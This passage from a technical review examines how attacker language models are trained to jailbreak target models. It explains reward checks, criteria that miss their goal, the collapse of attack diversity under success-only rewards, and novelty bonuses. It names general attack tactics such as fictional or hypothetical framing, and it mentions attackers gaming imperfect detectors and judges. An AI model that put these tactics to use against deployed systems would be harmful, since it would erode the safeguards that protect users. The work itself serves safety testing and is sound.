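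The third kind of check examines the attack instead of the answer. For example, Wallace and colleagues give no reward to an attack that changes something an outsider could not control. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses such a check to keep the attacker on its assigned goal. GPT-4.1 scores each attack for faithfulness to the goal, use of the assigned strategy and fluency, and the faithfulness score multiplies the rest. A fluent attack on an easier goal therefore earns almost nothing. However, the grader may also give low scores to attacks that disguise their purpose well.

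One attack may need more than one kind of check. For the hypothetical email that tells an agent to forward a user's tax documents to a stranger, one program could confirm that the attacker had changed only the email's text, and another could search the record of sent mail for the documents and the stranger's address. If the goal were instead to have the agent describe the user's finances in a reply, a language model would have to judge whether the description revealed private information.

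### Criteria that miss the goal

A criterion that is too broad rewards answers that do not achieve the goal. Beutel and colleagues instruct the model that writes their criteria to be specific, and to prefer "explains in detail how to embezzle money" to "explains how to commit a crime". With the second wording, an attacker assigned embezzlement could earn full reward for advice on shoplifting. But one example in the same prompt turns a request for a US senator's home address into the loose criterion "gives an address", which the senator's public office address would satisfy.

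Programs can also be too broad. Garak's malware detector checks only whether an answer contains code, because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. For example, an administrator may have good reason to delete the files in a sensitive directory. When Padmakumar and colleagues used this detector directly as a reward in an early trial, the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script. Another detector looks for personal data leaking through an image's web address. The target often had no personal data to leak, so it wrote a placeholder instead, which the detector could count as a success.

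The malware detector is also too narrow. It has no patterns for some programming languages, such as PowerShell, and often misses Python, so some attacks that did produce code counted as failures. This makes the target look safer in a test than it is. Using the detector as a training reward would also steer the attacker away from Python and PowerShell, even if the target were most vulnerable to requests for code in those languages.

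A sound criterion still fails if the attacker is pursuing a different goal. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model expand short goal descriptions into detailed prompts, and for some unseen goals the expansion changed the goal. The prompts about leaking data did not make clear that the target had to produce an image, which the detector searched for. The attacker pursued a related goal instead, and both its trained and untrained versions scored 0. Someone who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the target was secure. The researchers recommend carefully checking goal descriptions against the detector before using them.

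Even when the criterion matches the goal, it can be unclear whether an answer meets it. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the target sometimes refused the exact request but supplied code for part of it or for something related. How dangerous such an answer is depends on how hard the missing part would be to write, which they think a security expert would generally have to judge.

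## Why rewarding success alone narrows the attacks

Suppose an attacker earns a reward of 1 for each success and has found three attacks that always work. Its average reward is 1 whether it uses all three equally often or only one of them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with any yes/no reward, every mixture of successful outputs earns the maximum, and so does a single successful output repeated every time.

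This explains why training doesn't protect variety, but not why variety falls. In principle, the three attacks could stay as common as they were at the start. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall by a rich-get-richer effect: training reinforces a common successful attack more often than a rare one. For a simplified attacker that picks from a fixed list, they derive:

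$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the current probability of attack $i$, and $a_i$ is its reward minus the attacker's average reward. The left side is the speed at which attack $i$ gains on attack $j$.

For example, suppose an attacker uses one successful tactic 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the remaining 70% of its attacks fail. The average reward is 0.3, so $a$ is 0.7 for both tactics. The right side is 0.14 − 0.07, which is positive, so the more common tactic's lead grows. If we follow the equation forward and treat all failures as a single item on the list, the first tactic makes up about 92% of attacks and the second about 7% by the time 99% of attacks succeed. The ratio between them grows from two to one to about fourteen to one, although both tactics work equally well.

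A real language model generates all its attacks with the same weights, so reinforcing one attack also changes the probability of similar ones. This makes the result harder to predict than if the model picked attacks from a list.

### The calculation for 16 attacks

The group-relative advantage adds some details of its own. If $k$ of the $n$ attacks on one behaviour succeed, the average reward is $k/n$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

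$$A_{\text{success}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

With 16 attacks, the values are:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by $n$, as in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Software that divides by $n-1$ gives slightly smaller figures, such as 3.75 instead of 3.87.

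Early in training, most groups contain no success or only one. A lone success gets 15 times the weight of each failure, so training strongly reinforces whichever tactic happens to work first.

Later in training, most attacks succeed. Suppose 15 of the 16 attacks in a group are versions of a story that works, and the other is a new tactic that fails on its first try. The new tactic gets −3.87, the largest penalty possible in a group of this size, even if it would have worked on the next attempt. If it succeeds, all 16 attacks get zero, as they would if they were 16 successful near-copies, so the attacker learns nothing from having found a second tactic.

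Nothing in this calculation restores variety once it is lost. In Tava's experiments, the program excludes from the update any group in which every attack succeeds, so even the KL penalty has no effect on that group.

### Why the usual remedies only partly work

A KL penalty does give the attacker a reason to keep some variety, because the starting model is varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues work out what the penalty favours in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). For any two attacks $x_1$ and $x_2$, the best possible attacker $\pi^*$ satisfies:

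$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_1-R_2}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the attacks' average rewards. If the two attacks work equally well, the exponential equals 1, and the attacks stay in the same proportion as in the starting model. An attack that was a thousand times rarer than another remains a thousand times rarer, whatever the penalty weight $\beta$.

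Training magnifies small differences in success rate. Suppose one attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. With $\beta=0.02$, the exponent is 0.1/0.02, or 5, so training multiplies the ratio of the better attack to the other by $e^5$, or about 148. With $\beta=0.005$, the factor is almost 500 million.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every output the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero at the same optimum, and concludes more optimistically that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof rules out complete collapse at the optimum, but an attack with a probability of one in 500 million will almost certainly not appear in a batch of 1,536.

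Training may also miss the optimum. Dymetman shows that if each output either always or never succeeds, the optimum approaches the starting model with its failures filtered out and the proportions of its successes unchanged as $\beta$ shrinks. That distribution is desirable, but a model may be unable to represent it, whereas repeating one output is easy to learn.

Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so the easiest way for it to produce a correct sequence is to repeat the same symbol. At $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered ideal would have given about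 49% to the six correct sequences that use more than one symbol. Even when the model could use both earlier symbols, and so could represent the ideal, training collapsed at low penalty weights.

A higher penalty weight preserves more variety but reduces attack success, as Perez and colleagues found. Hong and colleagues found no weight that achieved both. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in mathematical training, where a larger penalty delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that the penalty helps when the starting model is capable but can hold training back when that model is weak, as untrained attackers often are.

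Sampling temperature controls how strongly the attacker favours its most probable next word. If one word has a probability of 99% and the only alternative has 1%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 91% and 9%. The attacker then varies its words more, but nothing directs the variation towards new tactics. Training can also undo the effect by further raising the probability of the words the attacker already favours. Hong and colleagues found that an attacker trained at a temperature of 2.0 produced more varied attacks than one trained at 0.7, but far less varied attacks than one trained at 0.7 with a novelty bonus.

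An entropy bonus rewards unpredictability directly. Entropy is highest when every option is equally probable and zero when one option is certain. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the bonus has the same weakness as the KL penalty because small differences in reward still become exponential differences in probability. In one experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a program moved around a grid with four equally good regions. It still concentrated on one region when trained with group-relative advantages and an entropy bonus.

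*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports the most direct test on attackers. The researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. The first had no entropy control. The second had a bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker usually commits to a tactic. The third used a method that keeps overall entropy steady by rebalancing the training signal from individual tokens.

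The bonus raised the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Raising the maximum strength of the bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent. The rebalancing method changed neither the embedding distance nor the success rate by much.

The researchers also read samples of the attacks. Without entropy control, the attacker almost always presented its request as material for a thriller or crime novel. With the entropy bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but every sample still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. They conclude that the collapse is in the attacker's tactics, which a bonus for unpredictable words does not diversify.

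### How much variety Tava's attackers lost

Tava's two studies, both from November 2026, measure the narrowing after each update. In the first, three attackers trained alongside their targets and were rewarded only for success. After each update, each attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 behaviours not used in training. Tava then calculated attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the untrained attacker's embedding spread that remained.

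After 24 updates, the three attackers had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so each had lost almost two fifths of its original spread. Over the same updates, the share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level within two updates. It did not drop below 0.75 times the original level in any run before the tenth update, so a developer who checked variety only at the start of training would have seen no problem.

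Hypothetical framing, a family of tactics that present requests as fiction or thought experiments, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. Its final share varied by run, at 79% in one and only 32% in another, which also used three other families regularly. Both runs lost about the same amount of embedding diversity, so attacks within each family can become more alike even when the tactic labels remain varied.

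Attack length complicates the measurement because longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training, and the attacks grew to as much as twice their original length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller but still clear, with results of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 for the three runs. The uncertainty is probably larger than the reported intervals, because Tava decided to stop after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the 0.75 threshold.

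### Tracing the cause

The study had no comparison group, so it could not show what caused the narrowing. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), added two comparison groups. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the target Phi-4-mini-instruct. A HarmBench classifier judged whether attacks succeeded, and the embedding model was bge-large-en-v1.5.

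Tava ran three versions of the training, called arms. In the co-trained arm, the target trained to resist successful attacks after every second attacker update. In the frozen arm, the target never changed. The third arm was also co-trained, but the attacker's learning rate was halved, so each update changed the attacker less. Each arm ran once, for 24 updates, all from the same random seed.

| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Co-trained, half learning rate |
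|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The success rates in the table come from the 26 test behaviours, with every arm's attacks tried on the same untrained target.

Training the target alongside the attacker seems to have delayed the narrowing of the attacks rather than caused it. As the target learned to resist some tactics, the attacker might have had fewer left that worked. If that had caused the narrowing, the attacks should have stayed more varied against a frozen target, but they narrowed sooner. ADR first fell below 0.75 after 10 updates with the frozen target and after 16 with the co-trained one. By the end, the difference between the two arms was within the range of chance. This may not hold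 for a target trained more heavily, because each target update here took only about 12 small steps.

The size of the delay is also uncertain. The two arms had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADRs differed by 0.16 after the second. The three runs in the earlier study, which also had co-trained targets, had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The 0.891 in the table is unusually high by comparison, so the typical gap from a frozen target may be smaller than the one in the table.

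The selection of training examples could also have narrowed the attacks by favouring one kind. In each batch, about 1,170 to 1,490 attacks had a nonzero advantage, but the program trained on at most 512 of them, chosen at random. Tava found that the chosen attacks were 0.98 to 1.01 times as varied as the full set, which makes this explanation very unlikely.

A third possible cause of the narrowing was a few large updates, but the arm with half the learning rate had only small updates until late in training and still lost about 30% of its variety. It kept more variety than the other arms partly because it had learned less. When Tava compared the arms at similar success rates, between 40% and 60%, this attacker was less varied than the co-trained one at the normal learning rate.

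### What the successful attacks had in common

The remaining evidence suggests that the reward causes the narrowing. For each of the 72 attacker updates in the earlier study, Tava compared the batch's successful attacks with all its valid attacks on the same behaviours. The successful attacks were more similar to each other in all 72 batches. This was already true in the first batch, before any training, so an attacker that learns to imitate its successes will narrow its attacks from the start. The 72 comparisons come from only three attackers, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 separate experiments.

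Attacks that resembled earlier successes also did better. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same behaviour in the previous batch. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed in the first half of training, and 10 to 14 points in the second. The advantage was about the same in all three arms and did not shrink noticeably after the target trained on the earlier successes.

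A modest advantage of this kind was enough for one opening to dominate. Tava tracked the most common four-word opening in each batch. In the co-trained arm, it appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks between updates 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% of them in the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the common opening.

The advantages in that arm changed as expected from the calculation for 16 attacks. Between updates 9 and 14, attacks with the common opening had positive average advantages, so training made them more probable. From update 17, their average advantage was close to zero because most attacks now used that opening. Attacks with other openings averaged between −0.12 and −0.18.

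Lone successes, which each receive an advantage of +3.87, explain only part of the narrowing. In the earlier study's runs, groups with only one success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage in the first three updates and only 2% to 8% in the last three. The attacks continued to narrow between those two periods.

Some evidence also counts against a simple version of this account, in which the reward directly amplifies whatever succeeds. If that were happening, a tactic family overrepresented among the successes in one batch should grow in the next. In the earlier runs, the correlation between overrepresentation and growth was close to zero (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), but it was higher in the three new arms (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The family labels are coarse and automatic, which could hide a real effect, but Tava did not directly measure whether rewarded attacks became more probable after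 an update.

### Why word overlap missed the change

Tava also measured variety by wording. For each pair of attacks on the same behaviour, this measure takes every sequence of three consecutive words and calculates the Jaccard distance:

$$J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of three-word sequences in each attack. The fraction is the number of sequences the attacks share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. A distance of 1 means they share none.

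The average distance was 0.95 after the first update and stayed within a few per cent of that value in every arm. Over training, the average embedding distance in the co-trained arm fell by almost half, from 0.211 to 0.109.

The two results are compatible because the same idea can appear in different words. "Write a short story in which a baker explains sourdough" and "Invent a tale where a character who bakes describes making sourdough" share no three-word sequence, but they use the same tactic for the same request. The attacks shared few such sequences to begin with, so the distance measure was already close to its maximum and was a poor guide to the variety of tactics. Even an identical four-word opening adds only two shared sequences, which lowers the distance between two attacks of about 55 words each by roughly 0.02.

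Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure, partly because attack length affects it. In the follow-up study, Tava adjusted for length, which raised ADR after 24 updates from 0.552 to 0.68 in the co-trained arm, from 0.519 to 0.57 in the frozen arm and from 0.705 to 0.84 in the arm with half the learning rate. All the figures come from one embedding model, and another might produce different similarity scores for the same attacks.

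### What Tava's evidence cannot settle

Each arm had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences between the arms. Even with the same seed, two identically configured arms differed early on.

With a single classifier as the judge, certain attacks may succeed more often either because the target is weak against them or because the judge tends to mark the resulting answers as harmful. The attacker would narrow in both cases, but in the second it would be converging on a flaw in the judge. Tava has not yet had people check a sample of the judge's decisions, which would help separate the two explanations.

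Tava also kept the reward the same in all three arms, with the novelty weight set to zero. The results make the reward the most likely cause of the narrowing, but the study could not test whether rewarding novelty would have kept the attacks varied without making them less successful.

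## Novelty bonuses based on wording and meaning

A novelty bonus is extra reward for an attack that differs from those in a reference set. It encourages the attacker model to try other tactics when one already works. Its effect depends on how the developer measures difference and which attacks are in the reference set.

### Randomness, spread and novelty

Entropy measures randomness, or how unpredictable the attacker's next attack is. Spread is how much the attacks in one batch differ from each other. Novelty is how much an attack differs from those the attacker wrote earlier. An attacker's output can have any one of these properties without the others.

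For example, an attacker might always write the same sentence but pick at random between two synonyms at ten points in it. Its output is quite random, with 1,024 equally likely attacks, but they all mean the same thing. An attacker that tosses a coin to choose between two unrelated attacks is far less random, but its attacks differ much more in meaning.

A model's answers can also have spread or novelty without the other. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, give two examples from mathematical training. A model could fill a batch with copies of one answer it has rarely given before, which is novel but has no spread. It could also give the same set of different answers in every batch, so that every batch has spread but only the first is novel.

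They also trained models with a bonus for each property. The history bonus shrinks as the model repeats an answer during training, and the batch bonus penalises repeats within a batch. With the history bonus, the model averaged 2.93 distinct answers in a batch of eight, barely more than the 2.88 it averaged with no bonus. The batch bonus raised this to 3.23. Over all of training, however, the history bonus led to more distinct answers and more solved problems than the batch bonus.

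Tava's attack diversity retention measures how varied the attacks are at one point in training, so an attacker that switched to a new tactic after every update but used only one at a time would score badly.

Song and colleagues can count how often an answer has appeared, because a program can tell when two mathematical answers are equal. An attacker can reword the same attack in many ways, so red-teaming bonuses have to measure similarity instead.

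### The terms of the curiosity reward

Hong and colleagues call their method curiosity-driven red teaming, after an older idea in reinforcement learning of rewarding a program for reaching situations it has not seen before. They add two kinds of term to the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

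The success reward $R(y)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply is toxic. The KL penalty has a very small weight, $\beta=0.001$.

The third term, the entropy bonus, is larger for attacks that the attacker is less likely to generate. It equals $-\log\pi$ multiplied by a weight, where $\pi$ is the probability the attacker assigns to the attack. The researchers set the weight to 0.01, so an attack with a probability of one in a million gets a bonus of about 0.14. The average of $-\log\pi$ over many of the attacker's attacks is the entropy.

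The KL penalty also contains $\log\pi$, so the two terms add up to $-0.011\log\pi+0.001\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reward for being unpredictable therefore has eleven times the weight of the reward for writing what the reference model would write. This is deliberate, because the reference model may be a poor red teamer.

The last terms, $B_i$, are two novelty bonuses, each with a weight of 1. Both compare the new attack with every attack the attacker has written during training.

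The first novelty bonus concerns wording and uses SelfBLEU, the score with which Perez and colleagues measured variety. *Texygen* (2018) introduced it for comparing text generators. It builds on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Take "Write a short story about a baker" and "Write a short poem about a baker". The first shares four of its six two-word sequences with the second, two of its five three-word sequences and none of its four-word sequences. Hong and colleagues use the negative of SelfBLEU as the bonus:

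$$B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x)=-\sum_{n}\text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x,n)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of earlier attacks and $n$ is the length of the sequences.

The SelfBLEU score depends heavily on $n$. One generator in *Texygen*'s comparison scored 0.916 for two-word sequences and 0.408 for five-word sequences. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that SelfBLEU is also slow on large collections, because the work grows with the square of the number of texts. An attacker that writes 100,000 attacks produces about five billion pairs. A survey, *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), cites research that found SelfBLEU weak at detecting mode collapse, which is the problem the bonus is meant to prevent.

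The second novelty bonus concerns meaning. It is the negative of the average cosine similarity between the embedding of the new attack, $\phi(x)$, and those of all earlier attacks:

$$B_{\text{Cos}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

The equation in the paper differs in two ways. It squares the lengths in the denominator, so the result would depend on the vectors' lengths unless they are all 1. It also shows a sum instead of an average. A sum would grow with the history until it outweighed the success reward, but the researchers say the bonus has the same range as that reward.

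### How the method performed

Hong and colleagues used models that were small even by 2024 standards. The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In the first task, it added a few words to the first four words of a film review, and another GPT-2 model continued the text. In the second, it read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth, which went to either a GPT-2 model or the 7-billion-parameter Dolly-v2, both trained to follow instructions. The researchers also penalised gibberish in the second task.

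The researchers compared the curiosity method with ordinary reinforcement learning, an attacker rewarded for eliciting varied replies, and two attackers that did not use reinforcement learning. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. On film reviews, the curiosity method elicited about as many toxic replies as the other trained attackers, but its attacks were much more varied. On instructions, it elicited more toxic replies and its attacks were also more varied. They suggest that a wider search helped there because effective instructions were harder to find.

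In tests with some terms removed from the reward, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased success and variety of meaning but did not affect variety of wording. The SelfBLEU bonus alone increased both kinds of variety, and all three bonuses together increased them most. Raising the weight of the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 1 considerably reduced success.

These results support the claim that unpredictability is a poor substitute for novelty. They are weaker evidence that the attacks were more useful, because the researchers measured variety with SelfBLEU and embedding distance, which they had also rewarded. The researchers also measured variety over all the attacks written during training, which suits a method that compares each attack with every earlier one. This measurement doesn't show how varied the finished attacker's next hundred attacks would be. Beutel and colleagues later tested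 the method against their own.

In the best-known result, the small attacker found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat to give replies a toxicity classifier flagged. Llama 2 7B Chat had extensive safety training, and its developer had reported no toxic replies on a standard set of test prompts. In a pilot study, 16 people made 100 attempts in total, and none got a reply that the classifier rated above 0.5.

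The examples in the paper make this less impressive. In one, the prompt asks about becoming a doctor. The model replies that this is not realistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gives the reply a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, the model denies that college football is a real activity. These replies are wrong and strange, but few people would call them toxic. The human participants were probably trying to elicit abuse, while the attacker was free to elicit anything the classifier would rate as toxic.

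### Varied replies from similar attacks

One method in the comparison was based on Casper and colleagues' variety bonus. Hong and colleagues describe this bonus as rewarding varied replies from the target, but Casper and colleagues say they use the target model to embed the attacks, then reward large distances between the attacks in a batch. The comparison is therefore better read as a test of rewarding varied replies than of Casper and colleagues' method.

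Against Dolly, the attacker kept asking nearly the same question, while the target's answers varied. A target usually samples its words at random, so one question can draw many different answers. An attacker could therefore earn the whole bonus for varied replies without finding a second method of attack. It could also do this by asking the target to pick a subject.

Ten unrelated attacks might all draw the same harmful paragraph from the target. A novelty bonus on attacks would then be high, while one on replies would be low because the replies repeat. A developer who wants to know how many ways there are past the target's defences needs the bonus on attacks. The bonus on replies can help a developer find out what kinds of harm the target can produce, though giving each attack a separate goal does this more directly.

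### Why the average over a long history fails

Suppose a new attack has a similarity of 0.2 to 99 earlier attacks and 0.99 to one other. It is almost a copy, but its average similarity is only 0.208, so it earns nearly the full bonus for being unlike the others. If the attacker keeps repeating it, the average rises slowly, reaching 0.5 after about 61 copies if the history contains 99 unrelated attacks, or about 61,000 copies if it contains 100,000.

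Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, prove a general version of this. If an attacker has written $t$ attacks and then almost exactly repeats the latest one, its bonus can fall by at most about

$$\frac{2}{t+1}$$

The largest possible fall is 0.002 after 1,000 attacks and about 0.000004 after 512,000, the number of attacks in each main training run. An attacker that finds one unusual attack can therefore repeat it with almost no loss of reward.

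Averaging also discards most of the history. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity to earlier attacks equals the dot product of the new embedding with the average of the earlier ones. Two very different histories with the same average embedding therefore give every new attack the same bonus. The bonus is highest for embeddings that point opposite that average, even if the attacker has already produced many attacks there.

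Zhao and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this when they plotted attacks in two dimensions. Attacks from the curiosity method had drifted mostly in one direction, while attacks from their own method covered the space more evenly. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what an embedding contains.

The wording bonus avoids the problem because BLEU, when given multiple references, uses the best match for each word sequence anywhere in the history. A single earlier copy therefore lowers the bonus, however many unrelated attacks the history contains.

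### Comparing an attack with its nearest neighbours

DiveR-CT applies the same principle to meaning. It averages the similarity over only the $k$ earlier attacks that are most similar to the new one:

$$B_{\text{sem}}(x)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{N}_k(x)}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k(x)$ is the set of those $k$ attacks, called the nearest neighbours. Zhao and colleagues use $k=16$.

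In the earlier example, the 16 nearest neighbours are the near-copy and 15 unrelated attacks, so their average similarity is about 0.25. This is only slightly higher than the whole-history average of 0.208, but it rises much faster with repetition. Once the history contains 16 near-copies, the nearest-neighbour average is 0.99, while the whole-history average is still only 0.31. The number of near-copies needed to reach 0.99 depends on $k$, not on the length of the history, and a single copy is enough when $k=1$.

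The researchers tested DiveR-CT with GPT-2 models in nearly the same set-up as Hong and colleagues. At a success rate of about 87%, its attacks were more varied than those of the curiosity method on all four measures they used. But DiveR-CT also treats success as a minimum to reach instead of a score to maximise, which could account for much of the difference. A fairer test of the nearest-neighbour bonus changes only the number of neighbours:

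| Method | Earlier attacks compared | Success rate | Variety of wording (SelfBLEU) | Average distance in meaning | Effective variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT | 16 nearest | 69% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| DiveR-CT | 1 nearest | 68% | 0.837 | 0.388 | 0.113 |
| DiveR-CT | All | 69% | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| Curiosity method | 16 nearest | 48% | 0.834 | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| Curiosity method | All | 44% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |

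In the last three columns, higher numbers mean more variety. The final column uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly distinct items a collection contains, so attacks grouped in a few tight clusters score lower than attacks spread evenly, even if the clusters are far apart.

In DiveR-CT, comparing attacks with the whole history gave the highest average distance, which that version rewards, but lower scores on the other two measures. An attacker that repeated a few outlying attacks would be expected to produce this pattern. In the curiosity method, switching to the nearest neighbours improved every measure, although the two versions also weighted success slightly differently. Most of these differences are about as large as the standard errors across three runs, so the experimental case against using the average is weaker than the mathematical one.

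Zhao and colleagues also trained the target to refuse the attacks that each method had found. Training on DiveR-CT's attacks made the target most resistant, followed by the curiosity method's attacks and then those from ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that variety is useful for defence, but the experiment again compared whole methods, so other differences between them may have contributed.

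### Choosing the reference set

The simplest reference set never changes. Padmakumar and colleagues had the untrained attacker write attacks for all the training prompts, then penalised the trained attacker for similarity to them, giving this penalty the same weight as success. In one setting, the bonus slightly reduced success on familiar goals, raised it on unseen goals and made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In another setting, which had worked best without the bonus, adding it made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers could not explain the collapse. In principle, a fixed set also lets the attacker repeat the same new attack without penalty once its attacks no longer resemble the set.

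A full history closes that gap, but it has drawbacks besides cost. It discourages the attacker from returning to an old tactic that failed early in training, even if the attacker has since become skilled enough to make it work. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses both of Hong and colleagues' similarity measures but compares new attacks only with earlier successes. Its penalty for a similarity of $s$ is

$$e^{ks}-1,\qquad k=\ln(11/6)$$

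so a similarity of 0.5 costs about 0.35 and a perfect match costs about 0.83. Close copies therefore cost slightly more than they would under a straight-line penalty. A developer who keeps only successes does rely more on the judge, because any attack wrongly marked as a failure stays out of the set.

A history can also miss copies written in the same batch. If a program adds attacks to the history only after scoring the whole batch, 256 copies of a new attack all earn the full bonus. Comparing attacks within the batch, as Casper and colleagues do, catches these copies without a history, but it doesn't stop the attacker from reusing the same varied set of attacks indefinitely. Song and colleagues argue that the two approaches complement each other.

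A batch usually contains attacks on many behaviours, so some of its diversity comes from the behaviours assigned. A developer can remove this effect by comparing only attacks written for the same prompt.

*MJ* (2026), which trains attackers to hold conversations of several turns, offers an optional bonus of this kind. It builds a table $L$ of the similarities between all $G$ attacks in a group and gives attack $i$ the bonus

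$$d_i=\log\frac{\det(L+I_G)}{\det(L^{(-i)}+I_{G-1})}$$

where $L^{(-i)}$ is the same table without attack $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, $\det$, is larger when the attacks point in more different directions, so the ratio measures how much variety attack $i$ adds to the group. For a group of two attacks with similarity $s$ and embeddings of length 1, the bonus is $\log\big((4-s^2)/2\big)$. This is 0.69 if the attacks are unrelated and 0.41 if they are identical. Only attacks whose main reward passes a threshold receive the bonus, so the attacker can't collect it for varied failures.

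A bonus within the group also restores the training signal that a success-only reward loses when all 16 attacks in a group succeed. If 15 of them are near-copies with the same bonus and the other is different and has a larger bonus, the different attack gets an advantage of +3.87. This is true however small the bonus's weight is, because the calculation divides by the spread of the rewards.

*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) compares groups with each other and uses this bonus early in training. At that stage, it rewards the attacker for varied attacks that match their assigned goal, because strictly requiring success at the start tends to confine the attacker to a narrow set of attacks.

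None of these methods includes the reference set in the attacker's input. If the set is a growing history, the same attack in response to the same instruction earns less as training goes on, and the attacker can adjust only after its reward has fallen. Beutel and colleagues instead give the attacker its own previous attempts as input and reward it for a new attack that both succeeds and differs from them. The attacker can then learn the general skill of using its previous attempts to produce something different. But the reference set contains only the attempts in the current sequence, so this bonus alone does not stop the attacker from beginning every sequence with the same attack.

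## Rewarding new tactics instead of new topics or new wording

A novelty bonus based on embeddings can reward an attacker for changing its subject instead of its tactic. Suppose an attacker has asked a model for a short story that explains sourdough. Asking next for a short story that explains how to change a tyre repeats the tactic, but the two prompts' embeddings are far apart because most of their words concern different things. Asking for an exam answer about sourdough is a new tactic, but its embedding is close to that of the first prompt, so it earns a smaller bonus.

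Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, measured the size of this effect. They had a language model write attacks that combined each of 50 harmful goals with each of several named tactics, then compared the attacks' embeddings in pairs. With one list of tactics and one embedding model, the averages were:

| What the two attacks share | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Goal and tactic | 0.717 |
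| Goal only | 0.649 |
| Tactic only | 0.347 |

Changing the tactic lowered the similarity by 0.068, while changing the goal lowered it by 0.370, more than five times as much. With a second list of tactics, a second embedding model, or both, changing the goal lowered the similarity 2.3 to 3.2 times as much as changing the tactic. A single model wrote all these attacks. If it followed its instructions about tactics loosely, the figures understate how much a real change of tactic lowers the similarity.

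Ordinary embedding distance can make attacks look more varied than they are, as it did for an existing attacker called ADV-LLM. Song and colleagues ran ADV-LLM on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and measured the distance between the embeddings of its attacks on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). The average was 0.305, not far below the 0.338 to 0.408 of the other attackers they tested. It fell to 0.004 after they removed information about the goal from the embeddings, which means the attacks were nearly identical apart from their subjects.

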